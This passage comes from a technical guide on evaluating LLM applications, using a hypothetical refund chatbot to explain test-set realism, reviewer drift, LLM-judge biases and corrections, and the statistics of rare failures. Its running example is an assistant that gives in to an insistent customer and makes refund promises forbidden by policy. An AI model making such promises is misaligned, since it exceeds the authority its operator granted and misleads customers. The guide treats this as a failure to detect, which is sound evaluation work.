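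A fairer comparison is between the most resource-intensive method and the best lightweight one. The resource-intensive method found sources for an extra 14.2% of real queries and an extra 32.9% of synthetic ones. Those synthetic queries were short keyword phrases, so making them short hadn't made them realistic. (*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, from 2025, also found that real search queries were shorter than model-written ones, in a small set of 82.) Synthetic questions made every search setup in the Warsaw study look better than it was, but made lightweight search in the Danish study look worse, so a team can't correct for the error by simply subtracting a few points from the score.

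Support conversations have many turns, so teams often have a second LLM play the customer. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 airline and retail tasks. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, which was also polite about three times as often. Simulated customers tended to give all the details up front and rarely got angry. The same support agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

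The people in that study were paid to play a part, so they weren't quite real customers either. Still, the difference between them and the simulators matters for the refund assistant, which seems more likely to make a forbidden promise when a customer keeps arguing. The simulators did little of that.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that played the customer could move an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. With human participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated results were off by an average of 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second, so they were less accurate for the group the agent served worse. The researchers also examined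 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and 24% of the human ones, so a team that relied on simulation might spend its time fixing the wrong things.

### When real conversations are private, missing or out of date

Recorded conversations contain names, addresses and sometimes health details. The hamel.dev guide suggests that teams first look for conversations they have permission to read, such as those of customers who agree to share them. If there are none, teams can work with experts who already have access or remove the sensitive details, with synthetic data as the last resort. But removing details can ruin a test. Without the delivery and request dates, nobody can tell whether the customer with the pinching boots was due a refund. Moving both dates by the same number of days would hide the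 real ones and keep the 40-day gap.

A team may also be unable to judge the answer in a saved chat if it didn't save the order record and the policy as they stood that day. Kucia and Gawlik couldn't match 49% of the students' questions to a single page, because the questions were ambiguous or depended on live data or the student's own circumstances. The retailer's equivalent is "where's my money?" Dropping such questions because they are awkward to grade makes the test set easier than real use. The assistant still has to look something up, ask a question or pass the customer to a person, and a reviewer can check whether it did.

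A new feature has no recorded conversations. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before launch and comparing their length and topics with those of the synthetic set. A retailer could also use old emails to its support staff, although people may write differently to a person than to a chatbot. Once the feature has users, the team can replay their recorded conversations through new versions of it.

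Even a good test set becomes outdated. If the retailer extends its deadline from 30 days to 45, the correct answer about the boots changes from no to yes, and the old test will mark that answer wrong. New products and new kinds of customers also change what people ask. The hamel.dev guide recommends updating the set through regular error analysis, and running a test less often or retiring it if it keeps passing. That makes sense for an expensive test of a minor fault, but a test for forbidden promises belongs with the regression evals and should keep running even if it always passes.

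Updating the test set makes scores harder to compare. If the assistant's pass rate falls from 96% to 93% after an update, the assistant may have become worse or the new conversations may be harder. The team can find out by running the previous version of the assistant on the new set, if it has kept that version and recorded which test set each score came from.

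## Grading outputs with people and with language models

Changing the graders can change a score, just as changing the test set can. Suppose Ana grades the refund assistant's conversations in April and passes 90%. By June the assistant has improved and she would pass 94%, but a stricter colleague, Ben, now grades half of the conversations and passes only 84% of those. The overall pass rate is 89%, so the assistant seems slightly worse than in April.

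### When the reviewer moves the score

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analyzed 2,611 live job interviews conducted by Zara, a voice-and-video agent from the recruiting firm micro1. Three reviewers scored the interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. They used a checklist with nine parts, such as delays, speech pacing and frozen video, which the researchers averaged into one index. The reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or sound that no longer matched the picture.

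One reviewer scored interviews in every batch. A second joined in May, scored about half of each batch from then on, and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first reviewer's in the same batches. (A standard deviation measures how widely the scores of individual interviews vary.) The batch an interview came from explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explained 16.2%.

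The second reviewer flagged critical failures 2.2 percentage points less often than the first, so the second wasn't simply harsher. The two disagreed most about delays, where someone has to decide how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all about whether the video froze. So no single adjustment for strictness would have worked for every part of the checklist. A refund reviewer could likewise be strict about tone but lenient about near-promises.

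Because the two reviewers' work overlapped, Zhang and Esposito could measure the gap between their scores within each batch and remove it. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the adjusted index rose by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. The first reviewer's scores also rose when analyzed alone, which supports the adjustment. But the rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% to 6.3% in May, then fell to 2.5%. Around a release in April, the checklist scores improved while critical failures became more common.

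The checklist also missed a drop in one reviewer's overall impression. It fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 on a version of Zara that micro1 was testing before release, while the checklist scores barely moved. That is a good reason to keep one open question on the form, however detailed the rubric is.

### How quickly grades go out of date

Zara's adjusted score also moved between releases, so old grades gradually became less informative. Zhang and Esposito estimated that if micro1 stopped grading and released nothing new, after about five weeks the uncertainty about Zara's current quality would be as large as the change around the April release, the biggest they had seen. From then on, the firm wouldn't be able to tell whether a change of that size had happened.

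The five-week figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches give little information about the rate of drift. Most of the movement came in a few jumps, including one in late May with no explanation in the firm's change log. Without that jump and the releases, the remaining scores are consistent with no drift. I would not apply the figure to another product, but a team with overlapping reviewers can estimate its own.

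Support tickets gave Zhang and Esposito a check that didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to mid-September, the number of tickets about interviews stayed roughly flat while the number of interviews about doubled. Relative to tickets about technical issues, interview tickets fell by about 10% a month. Many people who experience a failure never complain, so the researchers treat the tickets as evidence that Zara improved, but not as a measure of how much.

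The paper also lists several limits. The firm did not have a comparable agent that went unevaluated, so the study can't show that evaluation caused the improvement. The mix of candidates changed during the study, and if both reviewers had become more lenient, the agent would have appeared to improve even if it hadn't. A fault in the recording system may have caused some of the apparent critical failures.

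They advise having two people grade part of every batch, and never comparing raw averages when the reviewers have changed. They say the same applies to LLM judges, and that each new version of a judge should count as a new reviewer.

### One expert or several

For most small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends giving one expert the final word on quality. This avoids conflicting labels, but the expert has to regrade some old conversations to check whether their standard has changed.

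If several people grade, the guide has them label the same conversations independently and measure how often they agree. When most conversations are fine, this rate can overstate how well the graders agree on failures. Suppose two graders each fail 10 of 100 conversations, but only 5 are the same ones. They agree on 90 of the 100, but they would agree on about 82 if each had picked 10 at random. Cohen's kappa accounts for this by dividing their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (90 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.44. The guide then has the graders discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rule that caused them, and relabel the affected conversations.

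Human grading is also expensive. At $1 a conversation, grading all 100,000 refund conversations would cost $100,000 a day, which is as much as the assistant saves. The main attraction of an LLM judge is that it costs less.

### Building a judge and checking it

According to hamel.dev, the most common mistake with LLM judges is using one judge to catch too many kinds of error. It recommends a separate pass-or-fail judge for each failure mode, given only the parts of the trace it needs, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse. A judge for forbidden promises, for example, would need the conversation, the order record and the policy in force that day, which may differ from the one the assistant's search returned.

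Sometimes the judge lacks the evidence it needs, for example when the order record has no delivery date. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" in such cases, so that it is less likely to make up a verdict. A person can then read the conversation.

To check the judge, an expert labels 100 to 200 examples of each failure mode and of good conversations. hamel.dev suggests splitting them into three sets. The team can put the first 10–20% in the judge's prompt as examples and use another 40–45% to find where the judge and the expert disagree and revise the prompt. It leaves the rest untouched for a final test, which can reveal overfitting.

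The final test measures the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable outputs it leaves unflagged. Suppose the refund team's final test contains 50 forbidden promises and 100 good conversations, and the judge flags 45 of the promises and one of the good conversations. Its measured sensitivity is 90% and its measured specificity is 99%.

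To find those 50 promises at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team would have to read about 500,000 random conversations. In practice it would search for them or invent them. The promises that are easy to find may also be easy for a judge to spot, so the measured sensitivity could be too high.

Overall accuracy is a bad way to choose between judges when failures are rare. A judge that passed every refund conversation would be right 99.99% of the time and catch no failures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends Youden's J instead, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two versions of a feature, the difference between their flag rates will be about J times the difference between their true failure rates. For example, if J is 0.6 and the true failure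 rates are 10 percentage points apart, the flag rates will be about 6 points apart.

In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 outputs broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable outputs, while the other caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge was more accurate (90% against 85%), but the first had a higher J (0.61 against 0.49), so it would show differences between models more clearly.

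But J weights both kinds of error equally. A judge with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity has the same J as the refund team's judge, 0.89, but would raise ten times as many false alarms. Collot and colleagues advise looking at both error rates as well as J.

### What sways a judge

LLM judges respond to features unrelated to whether an answer is right. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers that should have tied. In some pairs, the answers differed only in that one had formatting such as headings and bullet points. The share of verdicts for the formatted answer exceeded the share for the plain one by 76 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68 for Claude Sonnet 4, but only 10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it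 73% to 97% of the time.

Three of the judges favored longer answers that added nothing, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the shorter ones. A team therefore has to test the judge it uses, rather than subtract a standard bias for all LLM judges.

Earlier research found that language-model judges often prefer whichever answer comes first. Soumik found almost none of this position bias and suggests that newer models have improved, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily see are tied. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text and found that some still changed their preference when the order of two different answers was reversed. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. When Soumik combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, Claude Sonnet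 4's agreement with human preferences rose by 11.5 percentage points. The best combination of model and method agreed with people only 71% of the time.

Language-model judges may also favor their own writing. This bias is hard to measure because a judge's own text may actually be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labels that identify an answer as the judge's own or another model's can introduce bias, so it makes sense to remove them.

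hamel.dev says that using the same model for the feature and the judge is usually fine if the judge agrees with human labels. That seems reasonable for a narrow pass/fail check, with one reservation. If the model misreads a clause in the refund policy, it may make a forbidden promise as the assistant and then approve it as the judge. The team would notice only if its labeled examples included that clause.

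Position bias can't affect a judge that sees one reply at a time, but tone still might. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* warns that judges often prefer assertive answers, even when they are wrong. A judge might therefore favor a reply such as "You'll have your money back by Friday" even if the date is wrong.

### Correcting the count for the judge's errors

A judge's flags include false alarms and leave out the failures it missed, so the share of conversations it flags isn't the failure rate. If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. Let r be the true failure rate and f the share of conversations that the judge flags. The judge flags a share of the failures equal to its sensitivity, and a share of the good conversations equal to 1 − specificity:

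f = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

f = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives the corrected rate:

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator is Youden's J. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They treat "correct" as the positive result, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.

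With 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a day's 100,000 conversations would produce these flags:

| True failure rate | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.01% (forbidden promises) | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

For forbidden promises, f is about 1.0089%, so the formula gives (0.010089 − 0.01)/0.89 = 0.0001, which is correct. But this works only because the example assumes that specificity is exactly 99%. If the team used 99.01% instead, it would estimate about 21 promises a day rather than 10, and at 98.99% it would get a negative number.

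The team's 100 labeled good conversations are far too few for that precision. Even if the true specificity is 99%, there is a 37% chance that the judge flags none of them, a 37% chance that it flags one, and a 26% chance that it flags two or more. With no flags, the team would estimate specificity at 100% and conclude that the assistant makes about 1,120 forbidden promises a day. With one flag, it would get the correct figure of 10 a day, but only by luck. With two flags, it would estimate specificity at 98% and get a failure rate of −1.1%.

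More labels help, but the team would need an impractical number of them. To bring the standard error from specificity alone down to 1 in 10,000, the size of the rate itself, the team would need about 1.25 million labeled good conversations. Anyone who read that many random conversations would find about 125 forbidden promises, enough to estimate the rate without the judge.

The correction works much better for common failures. If the true rate is 10%, mistaking a specificity of 99% for 98% or 100% moves the estimate only to 9% or 11%.

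Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of labels, and a rule for dividing labels between good and bad outputs. For estimating how often the forbidden promise occurs, the rule gives about 3 failures for every 100 good conversations, because almost all the uncertainty comes from specificity. The hamel.dev guide recommends 30 to 50 of each in the final test, when possible, which shows whether the judge can recognize both kinds of conversation.

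A judge doesn't always make the estimate more precise, either. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the judges produced a corrected estimate more precise than one based on the same number of human labels alone, though a judge did on an easier benchmark.

### When a correction reverses a comparison

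*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a team comparing two versions can get a badly wrong answer if it measures the judge's error rates only once and uses them for both.

Fiedler compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judges saw each model's reasoning but not its final choice, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler knew each model's true accuracy. In biology, it was 76.6% for Gemma and 71.8% for Qwen, a difference of 4.8 percentage points.

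With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma's raw score was 12.7 points below Qwen's. Fiedler then corrected both models' scores using error rates measured on Qwen's answers, which widened the gap to 33 points. This result was wrong, but its 95% interval of 19 to 49 points excluded zero, so it looked statistically significant.

The judge was harsher on Gemma, approving 75% of its correct answers compared with 99% of Qwen's. The shared correction treated that harshness as a difference in quality and then enlarged it. It assumed that both models had the same error rates, so it divided the raw difference by J. With Qwen's J of 0.38, a raw difference of −12.7 points became about −33. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the false certainty, but the judge was so inaccurate on Gemma's answers (J was 0.09) that the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

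The same could happen to the refund team with a common failure, such as an unclear explanation. Suppose 10% of the old version's replies fail and 8% of the new version's do, but the new replies are longer and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the good ones, up from 5%. If the judge catches 90% of the failures in both versions, it flags 13.5% of the old replies and 16.4% of the new ones. Correcting both figures with the error rates measured on the old version gives failure rates of 10% and 13.4%, so the team would reject an improvement.

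Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its uncertainty. A large difference is a reason not to share the correction between models, but sharing can also mislead when the difference is small. In mathematics, the models were almost tied and the difference in J could have been zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

### Using the judge to adjust human labels

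PPI++ is a different way to combine human labels with a judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed it from an earlier method called prediction-powered inference. It starts with the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then adjusts it according to how the judge's flags in that sample compare with its flags elsewhere:

r = human failure rate in sample + λ × (flag rate elsewhere − flag rate in sample)

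Suppose people read 500 conversations and mark 10% as failures. The judge flags 12% of the same 500 and 14% of 50,000 others, which suggests that the sample has a slightly lower failure rate than the rest. With λ = 1, the team adds the full 2-point difference between the judge's rates to its estimate, which becomes 12%. With λ = 0.5 it adds half the difference and gets 11%, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge and keeps 10%.

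The method sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. As the judge gets worse, λ moves toward zero and the estimate relies more on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by a smaller and smaller J. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method remains valid even when the judge's predictions are poor, because it doesn't assume they are correct.

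In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and most of its confidence intervals did not contain the true difference. It did well in mathematics. PPI++ also requires human labels for each version, which a shared correction was meant to avoid.

Researchers disagree about which method is the better default. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the original prediction-powered method gives more precise estimates than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Lee and colleagues object that the prediction-powered method becomes biased when the labeled set and the conversations being measured have different failure rates, whereas Rogan–Gladen doesn't if the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler's results show that those error rates can change.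 PPI++ seems the safer choice for comparing two versions, but it needs a fresh random sample from each, not a set that the team has deliberately filled with known failures.

A few hundred labels are too few for either method to measure how often the forbidden promise occurs. Even with the refund team's good judge, the best λ would be about 0.009, so PPI++ would rely almost entirely on the human labels, and the outputs people labeled would probably include no forbidden promises.

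### Letting the judge choose what people read

A judge that can't measure how often a rare failure happens can still help people find examples of it. Of the 1,009 conversations that the refund judge flags each day, 9 contain a forbidden promise. If staff instead read 1,009 randomly chosen conversations a day, they would find one such promise about every ten days.

Reading all the flags at a minute each would take about 17 hours a day, or roughly $500 if reviewers cost $30 an hour. The nine promises cost the retailer $1,800, so the review would pay for itself if staff could correct at least three of them before any harm was done. At 98% specificity, both the number of false alarms and the cost of the review would double.

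A second judge could shorten the list by checking the first one's flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 real promises and 10 false alarms would remain. The same phrases will often mislead both judges, though, so the team should test them together on labeled conversations before relying on those numbers.

Once people have read every flag, false alarms no longer distort the count. If they confirm nine promises a day and the judge's sensitivity is 90%, the true number is about ten a day. But if the 50 promises in the final test were unusually easy to spot and the real sensitivity is 45%, the true number is twenty. Reading more flags won't show which sensitivity is right, because the promises that the judge missed aren't among them. Only the random conversations that hamel.dev recommends adding to each batch could reveal a missed promise. If the judge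 misses one promise a day, 100 random conversations a day would include a missed promise about once every three years.

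## What a finite number of tests can show

Even if its graders never made a mistake, the refund team could test the assistant on hundreds of conversations and see no forbidden promise, because the failure is rare. The conclusions the team can draw from that result depend on how many conversations it tested and how it chose them.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Let p be the failure rate and n the number of tests. A single test avoids the failure with probability 1 − p. If the tests are independent, all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

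1 − (1 − p)^n

For the forbidden promise, p is 0.0001:

| Conversations tested | Chance of seeing a forbidden promise |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 300 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A sample of 10,000 conversations contains one forbidden promise on average, but 37% of such samples contain none.

The assistant handles 30,000 conversations in about seven hours, so collecting that many is easy, but grading them is expensive. At $1 each, the team would pay $30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

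Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same formula to argue that testing can't establish the reliability of software that controls aircraft or nuclear reactors. If such a system just meets a limit of one failure per billion ten-hour missions, engineers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure. The refund assistant fails far more often, but Butler and Finelli also point out that someone has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than producing it.

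### What a clean result rules out

In practice the team doesn't know p. It knows only that it ran n tests and saw no failures. To find out how high the failure rate could still be, it can look for the rate at which a clean result would happen just 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

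p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 300 tests without a failure, the upper limit is 3/300, or 1%. For the refund assistant, that is up to 1,000 forbidden promises a day. The true number is ten, but these tests can't show whether it is ten, several hundred or none.

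The "95%" in this limit describes the method. If the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than 5% of such test runs would show no failures. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 1%, which also depends on what the team had reason to believe before testing.

A high upper limit can result from running too few tests, so it is not evidence of a high failure rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, and the highest came from the smallest series.

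The rule also applies to each slice of the tests separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains this for side effects that no patient in a drug trial experienced. If only 30 of the 300 refund tests were late returns, the limit for late returns is about 10%, even though a forbidden promise is probably most likely there.

To show that the assistant meets its standard of at most one forbidden promise in 100,000 conversations, the team would need 300,000 tests without a failure, or three days of conversations. An assistant that only just met the standard would have a 5% chance of passing them all, and one ten times better would have a 74% chance. The team could run a larger test that tolerates a few failures, but it would have even more conversations to grade.

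### Error bars when some tests fail

Usually some tests fail, and the team wants to know how far the observed pass rate might be from the true one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For pass/fail grades this is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed pass rate and n is the number of tests. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of s. If 285 of 300 conversations pass, the observed pass rate is 95% and the interval runs from about 92.5% to 97.5%.

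This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using it for evals with fewer than a few hundred cases. If all 20 of 20 tests pass, the standard error is zero, and the interval includes only a true pass rate of 100%. They also simulated evals whose true pass rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. With 100 cases each, the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and the intervals for smaller evals contained it less often. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for small samples. For 20 passes out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

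When failures are rare, a few hundred cases are far too few for the usual confidence interval formula. If the refund team finds one forbidden promise in 10,000 conversations, the formula gives an interval from about −1 to 3 per 10,000, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 10,000, or between 2 and 57 forbidden promises a day at 100,000 conversations a day.

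### When the assumptions are wrong

These calculations assume that the test inputs resemble real use. Suppose forbidden promises happen only when a customer keeps arguing, that 1% of customers do so, and that the assistant gives in to 1% of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000. The failure would never appear in 30,000 tests where every customer accepts the first answer, but 300 tests where every customer keeps arguing would have a 95% chance of producing it at least once.

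The rule of three also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of the forbidden promises, the upper limit after 300 clean tests doubles to 2,000 a day.

Butler and Finelli note that their formula holds only if the failure rate is constant. If the team rewrites the prompt after 20,000 tests without a failure, it can't run another 10,000 and count all 30,000 unless it assumes that the new prompt fails no more often than the old one.

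Finally, the tests have to be independent, but many test sets contain groups of related cases. Suppose the team writes 30 scenarios and has an LLM reword each one ten times. If the assistant treats all ten versions of a scenario alike, the 300 tests count as only 30, and the limit after a clean result is 10% rather than 1%.

### How much less related cases are worth

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect using GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and scored a small model on each set. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with 10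 templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping increases the variance of a score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of cases in each group, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between groups. Related cases are as informative as unrelated ones if ρ is 0, and the extra cases in a group add no information if ρ is 1. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.74 for the mathematics templates, so with 10 variants each the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. By this measure, the 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 unrelated ones.

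Some related cases are less similar. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where ρ was typically about 0.03. Forty tasks from two projects still provided about as much information as 26 chosen at random. Rewordings of a refund request seem more like variants of a mathematics problem than different tasks in one software project, but the team would have to estimate ρ from its own results.

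The standard remedy is to calculate clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. Miller did this for DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Another method estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this, treating rewordings of the same question as a group.

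Both methods need a fair number of groups. When Qiu resampled whole templates with only 10 of them, the resulting intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When Qiu instead estimated ρ from a separate set of problems and widened the usual intervals to match, they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time for the grouped sets. It would be simpler for the refund team to write more scenarios with fewer rewordings of each.

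### Comparing two versions

A team often cares less about the exact pass rate than about whether a new version is worse. Suppose the refund assistant's pass rate falls from 90% to 87%, and the team tests each version on its own random sample. It wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and to detect a drop of this size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. The number of conversations needed for each version is:

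n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.03² ≈ 1,770

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket adds the variances of a single pass/fail result in each version. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many conversations. With 300 conversations per version, the team would detect the three-point drop only about one time in five.

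Large changes are much easier to detect. Anthropic's guide says 20 to 50 tasks are enough early in development, when each change tends to have an obvious effect. The formula supports this, since detecting an improvement from 50% to 80% takes only about 36 cases per version. Changes in the rate of rare failures take far more cases to detect. If a new prompt doubled the rate of forbidden promises from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the team would need about 235,000 conversations per version to have an 80% chance of noticing.

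Running both versions on the same conversations helps because neither version can look better by getting easier customers. The team can then study only the conversations where the versions differ. Suppose that in every 100 conversations, 6 pass only with the old version and 3 pass only with the new one. The new version's pass rate is still 3 points lower, but the variance of the difference for one conversation is 0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03² = 0.0891, compared with 0.2031 for separate samples. The team therefore needs about 780 conversations, each run through both versions, rather than 1,770 for each version.

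Pairing saves more cases when the two versions tend to fail on the same conversations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. For two models with similar scores, pairing therefore roughly halves the number of cases needed, as it does in the refund example. Two versions of one assistant may have more failures in common than two unrelated models do, so comparing them could take even fewer cases.

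Miller's worked example requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power, even with pairing. The example uses scores anywhere between 0 and 1 and assumes they don't change from one run to the next. Miller therefore suggests that new evals have at least 1,000 questions.

### Variation between runs

When the team runs the same conversation twice, the assistant may pass once and fail once. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from testing one set of cases rather than another. The variances of the two add up to the total variance of the score.

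A score that stays the same across reruns is therefore only weak evidence that the score is precise. Imagine an assistant that always fails on one kind of conversation, which makes up 10% of real use, and never fails on the rest. If the team reruns the same 300 conversations, the score won't change, but a fresh set of 300 would give a different score. Wang criticizes evaluations that measure only the spread between repeated runs, because that spread doesn't include data noise, the variation that comes from which conversations are sampled.

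Most differences between runs come from choosing tokens at random, but rounding differences caused by server batching remain even at temperature zero. In simulated conversations, the LLM playing the customer also adds variation, and an LLM judge can add more.

One way to see how much scores vary by chance is to run the same version twice and compare the results as if they came from different versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes a null test of this kind, in which any apparent difference must be noise. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Messing, who found that typical LLM evaluations report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

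Averaging several runs of each case reduces prediction noise but not data noise. In an example where the cases' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Miller calculates that two runs per case reduce the variance of the score by a third and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs could reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Averaging repeated runs can help more in paired comparisons, where Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models tested separately with one run per problem would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

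Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In the same example with true/false questions, a model at temperature zero always passes the questions it would otherwise get right more than half the time, and always fails the rest. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which averaging more runs can't reduce. The average score can also change. If the chances of passing range from one-third to 1, a true average of 67% becomes 75%. Testing at the temperature customers get also matters to the refund team for a more basic reason, because a forbidden promise that results from an unlikely choice of words might never appear at temperature zero.

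### Passing every time

*τ-bench* (2024) argues that one success in several attempts isn't good enough for a customer-service agent. It introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. It contrasts this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits programming tasks where a test can pick out the working answer. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time on a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

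To estimate pass^k for a conversation, the team runs it more than k times and calculates the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes. If a conversation passes 6 of 8 runs and k is 3, 20 of the 56 possible groups contain only passes, so the estimate is 36%. Cubing the observed 75% pass rate would give 42%, but with few runs that method overestimates pass^k on average.

The team also can't calculate pass^k from the overall pass rate. For example, two assistants might both average 90%. The first always fails on the same tenth of conversations, so its pass^8 is 90%. The second has a 10% chance of failing each time on any conversation, so its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. The first is easier to work with, because the team can identify the conversations it fails on and send those to a person.

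Rabanser and colleagues measure this kind of consistency separately from success. For each task they calculate (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that pass, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if it always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. The first assistant would score 1 and the second 0.64. They found that their overall reliability score, which includes consistency, improved only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose considerably.

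For the forbidden promise, pass^k with a small k is almost useless. If each conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the promise, pass^8 is still 99.9%. But the chance that all 100,000 conversations in a day avoid it is 0.9999^100,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

### More runs or more conversations

A team with only 300 conversations might run each one 100 times and hope to get the benefit of 30,000 tests. Whether that works depends on how the risk is distributed. In each row below, the overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and the percentages are the chances of seeing at least one forbidden promise:

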